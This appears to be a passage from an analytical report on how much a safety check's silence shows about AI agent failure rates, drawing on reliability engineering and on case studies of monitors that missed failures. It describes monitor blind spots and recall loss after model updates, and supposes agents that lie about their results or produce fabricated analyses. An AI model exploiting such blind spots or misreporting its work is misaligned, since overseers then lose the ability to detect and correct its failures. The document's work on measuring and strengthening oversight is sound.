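| Recall | Highest base rate, in failures per million runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 80% | 3.75 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0% | No limit |

With a recall of zero, the check would have raised no alarms even if every run had failed. N counts only the runs that the check read. If it read 900,000 of the million, the limit at 80% recall rises to about 4.2 per million, and that limit does not apply to the other 100,000 runs.

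The formula also covers a history with alarms, as long as staff have correctly judged all of them to be false.

Staff rarely know the recall exactly. When they planted 50 failures in the running example, the check flagged 40, which put its recall between 67% and 89%. If they use 67% in the formula, the limit on recall or the limit on the number of alarms could be wrong. To keep the total chance of error within 5%, they can allow 2.5% for each. The 67% already meets this standard because it is the lower end of a 95% interval, but the 3 in the formula becomes 3.7. A million runs without a true alarm then limit the base rate to 3.7 / (1,000,000 × 0.67), or about 5.5 failures per million.

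### A Bayesian example

The calculation so far assumes that the check was running normally, but Bayes' theorem can include the possibility that it was not. The analyst assigns a probability to each possible situation, multiplies it by the chance that the situation would have produced the observed history, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the check works and, independently, a 50% chance that the system is safe, meaning that it never fails. An unsafe system would have had five failures by now, on average. A working check has a recall of 80% and never raises false alarms. A check that doesn't work never raises any alarm.

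If the system is unsafe and the check works, the average number of alarms would be four. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. In the other three situations, there would certainly be no alarms.

| Situation | Probability before | Chance of silence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check works, system safe | 45% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Check works, system unsafe | 45% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
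| Check dead, system safe | 5% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Check dead, system unsafe | 5% | 100% | 9.0% |

The silence lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 10%. It also raises the chance that the check is dead from 10% to about 18%, because a dead check is always silent, while a working one had only about a 51% chance of being silent.

A longer silence barely helps. If the organisation waits until an unsafe system would have had ten failures on average, the chance that the system is unsafe falls only to 9.1%, and it never goes lower than that. More silence can rule out an unsafe system with a working check, but it cannot rule out an unsafe system with a dead one, which would stay silent forever. If d is the initial chance that the check is dead and u the initial chance that the system is unsafe, the floor is

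du / (1 − u + du)

Here it is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1%.

As long as the organisation relies on this check to learn about the system, only evidence that the check works can lower the floor. A single planted failure can provide that evidence. If the check flags it, the check is not dead, and the chance that the system is unsafe drops from 10% to 1.8%. Further silence can then reduce that chance towards zero. If the check misses the planted failure, the chance that the check is dead rises to 52%, and the chance that the system is unsafe goes back up to 27%.

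As with any planted failure, the result applies only to failures of the same kind, so the floor would remain for a system that fails in other ways.

The example also assumes that whether the check works is independent of whether the system is safe. A hurried team might well produce both a faulty check and an unsafe system. Suppose the chance of a dead check is still 10% and the chance of an unsafe system is still 50%, but nine in ten dead checks are on unsafe systems. The floor then rises from 9% to 15%.

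### False alarms as a sign of life

The check in the Bayesian example never raised false alarms, which made its lack of alarms easy to mistake for good news. The check in the running example has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it should raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million runs even if the agents never fail. If it raised none, the organisation should conclude that the check, its input or its alarm channel had broken, because a working check would have essentially no chance of producing that record.

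Staff would not have to wait for a million runs. By the rule of three, a working check has about a 5% chance of raising no alarm in 3,000 harmless runs. The chance falls to about one in 22,000 over 10,000 runs. The organisation could therefore page an engineer whenever 10,000 runs pass without an alarm. This rule would page somebody needlessly about once in 22 million runs.

If the check in the Bayesian example normally raises many false alarms, a history with the usual number of them is more reassuring than a silent one. A completely silent history would mean that the check is almost certainly not working. The chance that the system is unsafe would stay at 50%, because the organisation would have learned nothing about the system. If the check instead raised its usual number of alarms and staff correctly judged every one to be false, then it is working and has found no failures. The chance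 that the system is unsafe would fall to 1.8%, as it did after the successful planted test.

The number of false alarms can also reveal a partial loss of input. If the logs from half the agents stopped arriving, the check would raise about 500 false alarms instead of 1,000, and chance alone moves the count by only about 32. But the check can lose recall without any change in the number of false alarms, so counting them cannot replace testing with planted failures.

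Making a check more precise removes some of this evidence. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a working check would have a 37% chance of raising no false alarms in a million runs. Silence would then be weak evidence of a fault, so the organisation would need to test the check more often.

### Littlewood and Strigini on failure-free operation

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have a related problem. They want to show that software almost never fails, and a long test without failures is the best result they can get. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out how much such a test can prove.

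They assumed that the software does not change, that it fails at an unknown but constant rate, and that testing resembles real use. They also assumed that the engineers notice every failure and start with no useful knowledge about the failure rate. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance that the software runs for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another 9,000 is 10%.

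The standard for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Engineers with no other evidence would need to see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion without one. A single copy of the software would have to run for about 114,000 years to provide that evidence.

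Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but most of the support for the claim then has to come from that knowledge. In one example, engineers who test for 1,000 hours and want to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure essentially have to believe the claim before they start.

The same reasoning applies to a check that has raised no alarms, with an adjustment for its recall, r. After a million runs without an alarm, the chance that the next million contain no failure is r / (r + 1). This is 50% with perfect recall, 44% with a recall of 80% and 9% with a recall of 10%.

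Fixing faults as failures reveal them brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system, whose developers removed faults as they tested. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later fixes remove faults that cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

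A fix can also introduce a new fault, so part of the history no longer applies when the software changes. A developer that replaces the model behind its agents every month has only a month of history without alarms for the current model, unless it can show that the new model is no worse than the old one.

Engineers often rely on a good development method instead of a long test. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). The 90% in the Bayesian example could have come from eight earlier checks by the same team, all of which worked. Reaching 99% would take 98 such checks.

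In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their earlier basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt was now about the equipment that runs the tests and decides whether each result is correct. A fault in that equipment limits confidence however long the test lasts, much as a dead check does in the Bayesian example.

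The 1993 argument concerns how much reliability engineers can demonstrate, and some systems may be far more reliable than anyone can prove. Littlewood and Strigini say the limit on what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can feasibly collect. They reject the fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers have attributed to them.

### Choosing what to believe beforehand

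Many analysts try to avoid strong prior beliefs by using a neutral prior, but there are several. The uniform prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior, also common, gives more weight to very low rates. After a million runs without a failure, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 3.0 failures per million and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.9. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that neutral priors can give conflicting results when no events have occurred, and recommends using existing knowledge instead.

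According to the paper, a cautious limit can also lead to worse decisions later. Suppose an organisation knows well that its old system fails twice in a million runs, and a new one has completed a million runs without failure. A manager who compares the old system's rate of two with the new system's upper limit of three will keep the old system. But with the uniform prior, the average estimate for the new system is about one failure per million, so the manager should expect about twice as many failures from the old system as from the new one.

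In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs that evidence supports, such as a 90% chance that a system meets its safety goal. Many complete prior distributions fit such a statement. The assessor then uses the one that gives the least favourable answer to the question being assessed.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles without a fatality a company would need before it could claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. They assumed that every mile carries the same small risk, independently of other miles. The company's goal was to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and before any road test it had confidence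 θ that it had succeeded.

In the least favourable case, the whole probability θ lies exactly at the goal and the rest lies only just above the rate that the company wants to claim, where testing takes longest to expose the problem. With p for the claimed rate and ε for the goal, the number of miles is then approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The 19 comes from the 95% confidence, since 95 divided by 5 is 19.

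| Method | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Rule of three, without prior beliefs | 275 million |
| Conservative method, 90% confident of the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative method, 10% confident of the goal | 476 million |

Strong prior evidence thus shortens the test by three-quarters, but the test becomes longer than the rule of three requires if the prior evidence is weak. The company would have to justify its 90%, for example by showing that engineers have verified the design of a simple backup system. It could not claim a rate better than its goal, however much driving it did, because it had no prior evidence for one.

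The same formula works for agents if Nr replaces the number of miles. Suppose an organisation's goal was one failure in ten million runs, and it has a million runs without an alarm from a check with 80% recall. It can claim a base rate below about 1.0 per million if it was 90% confident beforehand of meeting the goal, or below 6.5 per million if it was only 10% confident. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.75 per million.

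A single failure greatly increases the mileage this method requires. To support a stricter claim of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, a company with 90% prior confidence would need about 186 million miles without a fatality. With one fatality, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the company would need 3.9 billion miles.

They also considered what happens when the company updates its software after 69 million miles without a fatality. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no further testing. If the company is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If it is 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed, because this belief is weaker than the company's initial belief that the old version met its goal.

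An extremely long quiet history for the old version can make the new one harder to approve. The longer the old version runs without a fatality, the more likely it is to be almost perfect. The new version could still be both worse than the old one and unsafe, and in the least favourable case this small doubt grows until it largely determines the result. The researchers call such a history "too good to be true".

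Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to find the lowest probability, given the assessor's limited beliefs, that software will handle its next m demands without failing. Their example is software that acts only when needed, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They assumed that the software's successes and failures on different demands are independent.

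With the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure support a 99% chance of handling the next 46. Salako and Muhammad then kept only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior with those probabilities, the same claim required 46,861 demands without failure. Most of the shorter test's apparent strength came from details of the uniform prior that an assessor might be unable to defend.

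Even the number that is ten times larger may be unsafe for some purposes, because the least favourable prior for one question can be too optimistic for another. The assessor therefore has to repeat the calculation for each claim. Salako and Muhammad also note that failures may cluster, and that even small departures from independence can change the results a lot.

### A monitor that might be perfect

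Software with no faults will never fail, however long it runs. Few engineers would claim that a large program has no faults, but they might for a very simple one. Littlewood and Rushby (2009) used this possibility in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* to assess a complex system that has a simple monitor.

The fact that two ordinary programs would both have to fail isn't enough to support a strong claim. Some demands are harder than others, so if one program fails on a demand, the other is more likely to fail on it too. If each program fails on one demand in 1,000, the rate of joint failure is usually higher than the one in a million found by multiplying the two rates.

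Multiplication works better when one of the two may be perfect. Perfection is a property of the whole monitor, so the system's failure at a given moment provides no information about whether the monitor has it. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect monitor misses every failure. They conclude that the rate of undetected failures is at most

M + F × P

where F is the system's failure rate, P the probability that the monitor is imperfect and M the rate of undetected failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor. The formula also assumes that the assessor's beliefs about F and P are independent once M has absorbed the shared causes.

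Suppose a system fails in 100 of every million runs, its monitor has a 10% chance of being imperfect, and shared causes add one undetected failure per million runs. The limit is then 1 + 100 × 0.1, or 11 undetected failures per million runs. This is an average that reflects the assessor's uncertainty about the monitor. Apart from the shared causes, there is a 90% chance that the monitor misses no failures and a 10% chance that it misses some, up to all 100.

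Littlewood and Rushby give a fuller numerical example for a related design, in which either of two systems can shut down a reactor. The complex system fails on one demand in 1,000, and the simple one has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these gives one in a million. They then add one in 100,000 for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000. Shared mistakes account for more than nine-tenths of it, so improving either system would hardly change the result.

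If a monitor were perfect, a history without alarms would mean that no failure had occurred. But a single known miss shows that a monitor is not perfect, so the formula cannot help with the check in the running example, which misses a fifth of failures, or with the language-model monitors that have missed failures in published tests. It is better suited to a check like Rushby's fuel-pump rule, which engineers can state exactly and verify mathematically.

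Even then, the monitor is perfect only at applying its rule. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. An automatic monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, so it flagged the aircraft's data system as faulty and triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor had applied its rule correctly, but the rule was wrong. A rule can also fail to cover a real failure, in which case a perfect monitor would stay silent.

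### When silence is strong evidence

A history without alarms can nevertheless be very informative when the organisation knows the check's recall and how many runs it read. If a check with a recall of 10% reads a million runs and raises no alarms, the limit on the failure rate is the same as if a person who never makes a mistake had read 100,000 random runs and found no failures. That limit is about one in 33,000, whereas the audit of 3,000 silent runs still allowed a failure rate of one in 1,000. The check gives a lower limit despite its low recall because it reads every run.

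A history without alarms can also rule out specific worries. If agents fail in 100 of every million runs, a check with a recall of 10% should raise ten true alarms in a million runs, and the chance of it raising none is only about one in 22,000. Recall would have to be 3% or less for that base rate to be consistent, at the 5% level, with a million runs without an alarm. Someone who suspects such a rate therefore has to argue that the check misses almost all failures, and a modest number of planted failures could settle whether it does.

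The reliability literature contains enormous numbers because it deals with claims of extremely low failure rates. Zhao and colleagues also considered vehicles for farms and industrial sites, where a company might need to show only that failures occur less than once in 1,000 miles. If the company was already 90% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, fewer than 1,000 miles without failure would be enough. Many failures of AI agents are closer to this case than to a plane crash. An organisation that can tolerate one misplaced file in 10,000 runs could support a claim that the rate is no higher than that with 37,500 runs without an alarm, if its check has a recall of 80%.

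Comparisons over time need even less information about the check. Suppose the check raised 80 true alarms in one million runs and none in the next million, after the developer had retrained the agents. If recall was the same in both periods, it cancels out, and the base rate fell by at least 96%, with 95% confidence, whether recall was 80% or 10%. Planted failures and a steady number of false alarms can help show that the check did not change. The comparison would still mislead if the retrained agents had begun to fail in ways that the check could not recognise.

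## Quiet histories that misled

Even if a check is running, people may see no alarms for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, all of which have occurred in practice. The check may not cover the activity, its alarms may never reach anyone, or someone may have raised its threshold. The system may fail in a way the check cannot recognise, or the period may contain little for it to detect.

### Six causes of silence

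The US credit agency Equifax had a device that inspected traffic on one of its networks, but it stopped working when a security certificate expired, and nobody noticed. Attackers broke in on 13 May 2017. Over 76 days, they sent 9,000 queries to 48 databases and found personal data 265 times. Equifax renewed the certificate on 29 July and immediately noticed suspicious traffic. The House Oversight Committee (2018) found that the device had been inactive for 19 months. A Government Accountability Office report, which Shostack + Friends Blog quotes, puts the expiry at about ten months before the breach. On either count, the device had been silent for months before the attack, and its silence gave Equifax no information about the traffic it should have inspected.

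U.S. Bank's automated monitoring checked customers' transactions for money laundering, but it did not cover the Western Union transfers the bank processed for people who were not customers. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, a 2018 press release, nobody investigated such transfers even when employees reported them. OpenAI had the same kind of gap in coverage before the Hugging Face break-in, when it ran evaluations without monitoring.

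The same bank also limited its alerts to the number its staff could handle. To test the limits, employees investigated some of the transactions that the limits had excluded. They regularly found that more than 25%, and as many as 80%, should have been reported to the authorities. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, found that the bank stopped the tests but kept the limits. When the bank later reanalysed six months of activity, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports. A cap also hides trends, since the number of alerts would stay about the same even if money laundering doubled.

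Alarms can also fail to reach a person. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant made of AI agents whose gateway, the program that passes messages to and from the user, went down for nine hours. Three separate alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A program meant to keep the gateway running wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked.

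The same assistant later provided examples of the other two causes. In August 2026 its operator noticed that a nightly summary contained a made-up category of source reliability. A check for false but plausible content had raised no alarm because none of its rules covered such labels. Earlier that summer, the check had raised no alarms for 12 days. The operator also found no failures of the relevant kind in that period, so there may have been nothing to detect.

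### Failures behind passing tests

Wu's assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one computer and sends reports to its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. By June 2026 it had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Wu investigated 22 incidents from April to June in which the system failed while every automated indicator showed that it was healthy. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. About 70% were found because a person noticed something odd in the assistant's output, such as a shallow summary or a missing report.

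In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to a language model to fail, producing an error message. A bug stored the message among the day's news, and another model read it and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face. No check raised an alarm because each program had completed its task. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible".

The program that ran the checks looked for each check's code in one field of a file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran empty code for each of them and recorded a pass. Wu found the fault by deliberately breaking a rule that a new check was supposed to enforce and seeing that the check still passed.

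The longest silence lasted 60 days, while the operating system was blocking a backup. The same restriction blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. Wu has since made the tools report missing permissions separately.

Wu also asked whether the audits in place before 15 of the incidents could have caught them, and whether the audits added afterwards would block a repeat.

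| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Could the earlier audit have caught it? | 0 of 15 |
| Could it have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Would the new checks block at least half of such failures? | 13 of 15 (87%) |

In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu concludes that audits are good at preventing repeats but cannot predict new failures. The 87% supports the claim about repeats, although with 15 incidents the 95% interval runs from 62% to 96%, and the figure is Wu's judgement about repeats that mostly have not happened. The 0% is weaker evidence for the claim about new failures, because Wu included only failures that had reached the user's system unnoticed, which excludes any problem an audit had caught earlier. Wu makes the same point about the software tests, which caught almost none of the 22 incidents.

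### A check that knew only old failures

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a later attempt to automate part of the human reader's work. Every morning, a check reads the assistant's reports and applies five fixed rules that look for signs of past incidents, such as error codes in a news summary. If a rule finds something, a language model judges the report and must quote its evidence word for word. The check discards any quotation that does not appear in the report.

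A check that reads reports could have fully covered only three of 24 past incidents and partly covered another five. The other 16, such as jobs that never ran, left nothing for it to read.

Wu tested the rules on 14 examples. They caught all six failures of known kinds but none of the four of new kinds, such as a false claim that a conference had accepted a paper. They raised no false alarms on four sound reports. For each of the six known cases, Wu then disabled the rule meant to catch it, and the case went undetected. This shows that the intended rule had caught each failure. An alarm alone cannot show this, because another rule or a check that flags everything could also have raised it.

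The four misses are consistent with a recall of up to 53% on new kinds of failure, but the check's design makes a low figure likely. Wu hopes that the language model will recognise new kinds. However, in normal operation it receives only reports that a rule has already flagged, so a new kind of failure that triggers no rule never reaches it. Adding examples to the public test set will not show the true recall, because Wu files any new example that the rules fail to catch under "new kinds". That category therefore gains only misses, and the recall measured on it will always be close to zero.

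### Rules for reporting a quiet period

Wu first ran the check in a trial mode, in which its alarms affected nothing. Its first run wrongly flagged repeated star ratings from about ten sources. Wu corrected the rule that day, and the check then raised no alarms during the 26 days of the trial. Wu switched it to live use on 25 July, and it raised no alarms on the 12 live days that counted towards the study.

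Before reading the trial data, Wu set three conditions for going live. The check had to have no uncorrected pattern of false alarms, use almost no resources on quiet days, and have either one confirmed true alarm or a period without any alarms. A check that did not work at all would have met all three conditions. Wu also tested the switch to live mode before using it and found that the switch did not work. Without that test, the check would have stayed in trial mode while appearing to be live.

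A second set of rules governed how Wu would report the live period.

| Rule | What it required |
|---|---|
| A recorded data field, not a report's label, decides whether a day counts as live. | Wu left out the first live day, because the field did not exist yet. |
| Wu may not give a figure for precision if there were no alarms. | Wu reported precision as undefined, since it would have been zero divided by zero. |
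| A failure within the check's scope that a person finds first counts as a miss. | Wu recorded no misses, because nobody found such a failure in the 12 days. |
| Wu must publish a quiet result and must not present it as a success. | Wu reported that the check's live performance remained unmeasured. |

The precision rule kept developers from describing 12 days without a false alarm as "100% precision" when nobody had seen the check make a correct detection in live use. The quiet period did support the narrower claim that switching the check on was unlikely to give the operator many false alarms. If days are independent, 38 days without an alarm across both periods suggest that this version would raise one on no more than about 8% of days under similar conditions.

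The reporting rules were also less strict than they appear. Wu says in the paper's summary that they were fixed before the live period began, but later dates them to 31 July, several days into it. Nobody outside the project reviewed them. In October, Wu counted 56 more live days without an alarm but declined to analyse them, because the rules require an end date to be set before anyone reads the data. But that count already reveals the main result, so it is too late to set an end date for those days.

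Failures did occur during those 56 days. Besides the invented reliability category, the operator noticed that a nightly summary had taken nearly all its sources from a single month. Both reports looked plausible, and a person found both problems first, so they would probably count as misses under Wu's rule. Wu wrote a new rule for each kind of failure within a day.

### Ten failures of the check itself

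Wu also kept a log of the check's own faults during the study.

| Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| For five days, it read only three disabled jobs. | A person followed up an odd remark in its report. |
| It read part of a document and claimed that the document was cut off. | A person looked at the original. |
| It saved the results of previews as if they were real. | Code review |
| For about two months, its software tests added invented failures to its real records. | Wu examined the data before going live. |
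| The switch for live mode was not connected. | Wu tested the switch before going live. |
| Its first live report stated that alarms would affect quality scores, but they could not. | Code review |
| It could show the model's confidence that a report was sound as confidence that it was false. | Code review |
| It would have recorded a success if it had failed to save its report. | Code review |
| It twice accused a working program of failing. | A person questioned its reports. |
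| It did not recognise some codes for failed jobs, so it could have recorded a day of failures as normal. | Code review |

Several of these faults would have produced a record without alarms. A check that reads only disabled jobs has nothing to flag, and one that ignores failure codes can record a day with failures as a good one. The check found none of the ten faults by itself, though a remark in its output helped identify the first. Wu's first draft listed only eight of them.

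Later code reviews found similar faults in other parts of the system. A scan for leaked passwords printed the same "no leaks" message whether it found none or could not run. An alert meant to fire when all the language models were unavailable searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert's test passed anyway, because the test supplied the phrase.

Both studies come from one system with one operator, who Wu acknowledges may be unusually attentive. Wu and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, built the system and labelled its incidents, and no independent person checked the labels. Claude also drafted both papers under Wu's supervision. Outsiders can recheck many of the counts in a public archive, but the frequencies may be very different in other systems. The 67 empty checks and the silent failures in August are better evidence that such things happen than of how often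 they happen.

### Why a record does not carry over to a new version

A quiet history applies only to the versions of the system and the check that produced it. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) examines whether a monitor stays effective as the system it watches improves. The researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it. A separate monitor, which detected obstacles with a laser sensor and applied the brakes, stayed the same throughout.

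Each version attempted 2,400 trips without the monitor. The researchers then replayed every trip and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds before a crash. The next table compares the results for two of the versions, averaged over four levels of traffic.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 58% |
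| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

Further training made the driver safer but the monitored car more dangerous. An engineer who assumed the monitor would still prevent the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues explain that the monitor's success depends on which hazards the driver creates. Training can teach the driver to avoid the hazards that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining hazards are too hard for the monitor. The simulated car crashed far more often than any real car, and the study followed only one course of training, so the researchers present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

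The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose the 100 failures in the running example are 80 deleted files and 20 lies about results, and the check flags every deletion but no lies. Its recall is 80%. The developer then retrains the agents, and the next million runs contain eight deletions and 32 lies. Failures have fallen from 100 to 40 and true alarms from 80 to eight, but misses have risen from 20 to 32 and recall has dropped to 20%. Someone who watched only the alarms would think the agents had become ten times safer.

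An update can also make the check worse at reading the system. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studied small classifiers that look for warning signs in a language model's internal activity, as the first layer of OpenAI's system does. Duan trained them on two open models, updated the models and retested the unchanged classifiers. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, and counted a drop of at least 0.05 as large.

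| Update to the model | Share of tests with a large drop |
|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely) | 2% |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on | 43% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | 54% |

The loss also depended on what the classifier detected. Classifiers that detected personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for those that predicted whether a request called for refusal. The information a classifier relied on was usually still in the model but had moved to a different pattern of activity. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired every affected classifier by realigning the new activity with the old, without new labels. But a classifier gives no sign that it has lost recall, so a developer may not know that it needs repair.

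For these reasons, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against assuming that evidence about one configuration is still valid after a material change. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, treats renewing a system's safety claim as a separate task from updating the system, and a successful update can leave that task undone. A developer of AI agents could repeat its tests with planted failures after each update and, until it has the results, count only the quiet runs since that update.

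### Near misses and cancelled audits

People tend to read a lack of harm as a sign of safety even when they know luck was involved. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss made riskier choices than people who did not.

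A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the response depends largely on whether people see the event as a disaster that did not happen or as one that almost did. Leaders may have some influence over how people see it. In a study of problems during uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010, staff recognised more of them as near misses when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project (BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*).

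When a safety check monitors AI agents, a near miss may leave no trace in the detection record. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer's database and fails only because its password has expired, and the check raises no alarm. A team that counts the check's failures will record a miss, which is valuable evidence about recall obtained without any harm, but a team that counts only harm will record nothing unusual.

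A quiet period also makes audits look wasteful. If staff in the running example audited 3,000 random silent runs after every million, there would be a 79% chance that four audits in a row found nothing, although the check would have missed 80 failures in that time. A manager could easily conclude that the audits had served their purpose. If the manager then stops them, the organisation will learn of even fewer failures, which will seem to justify the decision.

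U.S. Bank stopped its tests because they had been finding problems, which is a worse reason than confidence. But either reason for cancelling an audit has the same effect on the record. An organisation can guard against both by setting a minimum amount of auditing in advance and allowing cuts only when separate evidence, such as planted failures, shows that recall is high. Wu kept reading the assistant's output each week as a user would, and human reading caught both failures that the check missed in August.

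### When the quiet is real

A team that has fixed problems successfully should expect fewer alarms, so silence is not always suspect. Wu had spent months keeping error messages out of the language models' input and labelling the reliability of sources. In one job, the patterns of fabrication that these measures targeted fell by between 53% and 92%. Code reviews during the live period also removed several faults before they could affect a report. The 12 quiet days may therefore reflect a better system, but Wu acknowledges that the live data cannot distinguish "nothing to catch" from "cannot catch".

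Other data can distinguish between explanations for a fall in alarms. Suppose that true alarms in the running example fall from 80 to eight, and that the check at first flagged every deletion but no lies. The next table compares three possible explanations, assuming that staff plant 50 deletions and that people independently find a fifth of all failures.

| | The agents fail less often | The check has got worse | The agents now mostly tell lies |
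|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and lies in a million runs | 8 and 2 | 80 and 20 | 8 and 32 |
| True alarms | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Planted deletions that the check flags | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Failures that people find | 2 | 20 | 8 |

Planted deletions show whether the check has got worse, but not whether the agents have improved or are failing in a new way. The number of failures that people find can show this, because they would find about eight instead of two if the agents were failing in a new way. This works only if people search as hard as before, so the organisation should record how many hours they spend reading output and how many runs the check reads.

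Staff can also run the current check on the old records. If it still flags the 80 deletions, it has not become worse at recognising them in those records. If it flags only eight, the check probably caused the fall in alarms. This test takes little work, but its result may not apply to records from retrained agents.

Wu could collect the missing evidence in a similar way. Someone who had never seen the rules could write 20 false but plausible reports of new kinds and add them to copies of the assistant's daily output. If the check flagged none of them, Wu could be 95% confident that its recall on such reports was below 14%. The check's 94 days without an alarm would then be very weak evidence that the assistant had stopped inventing things.
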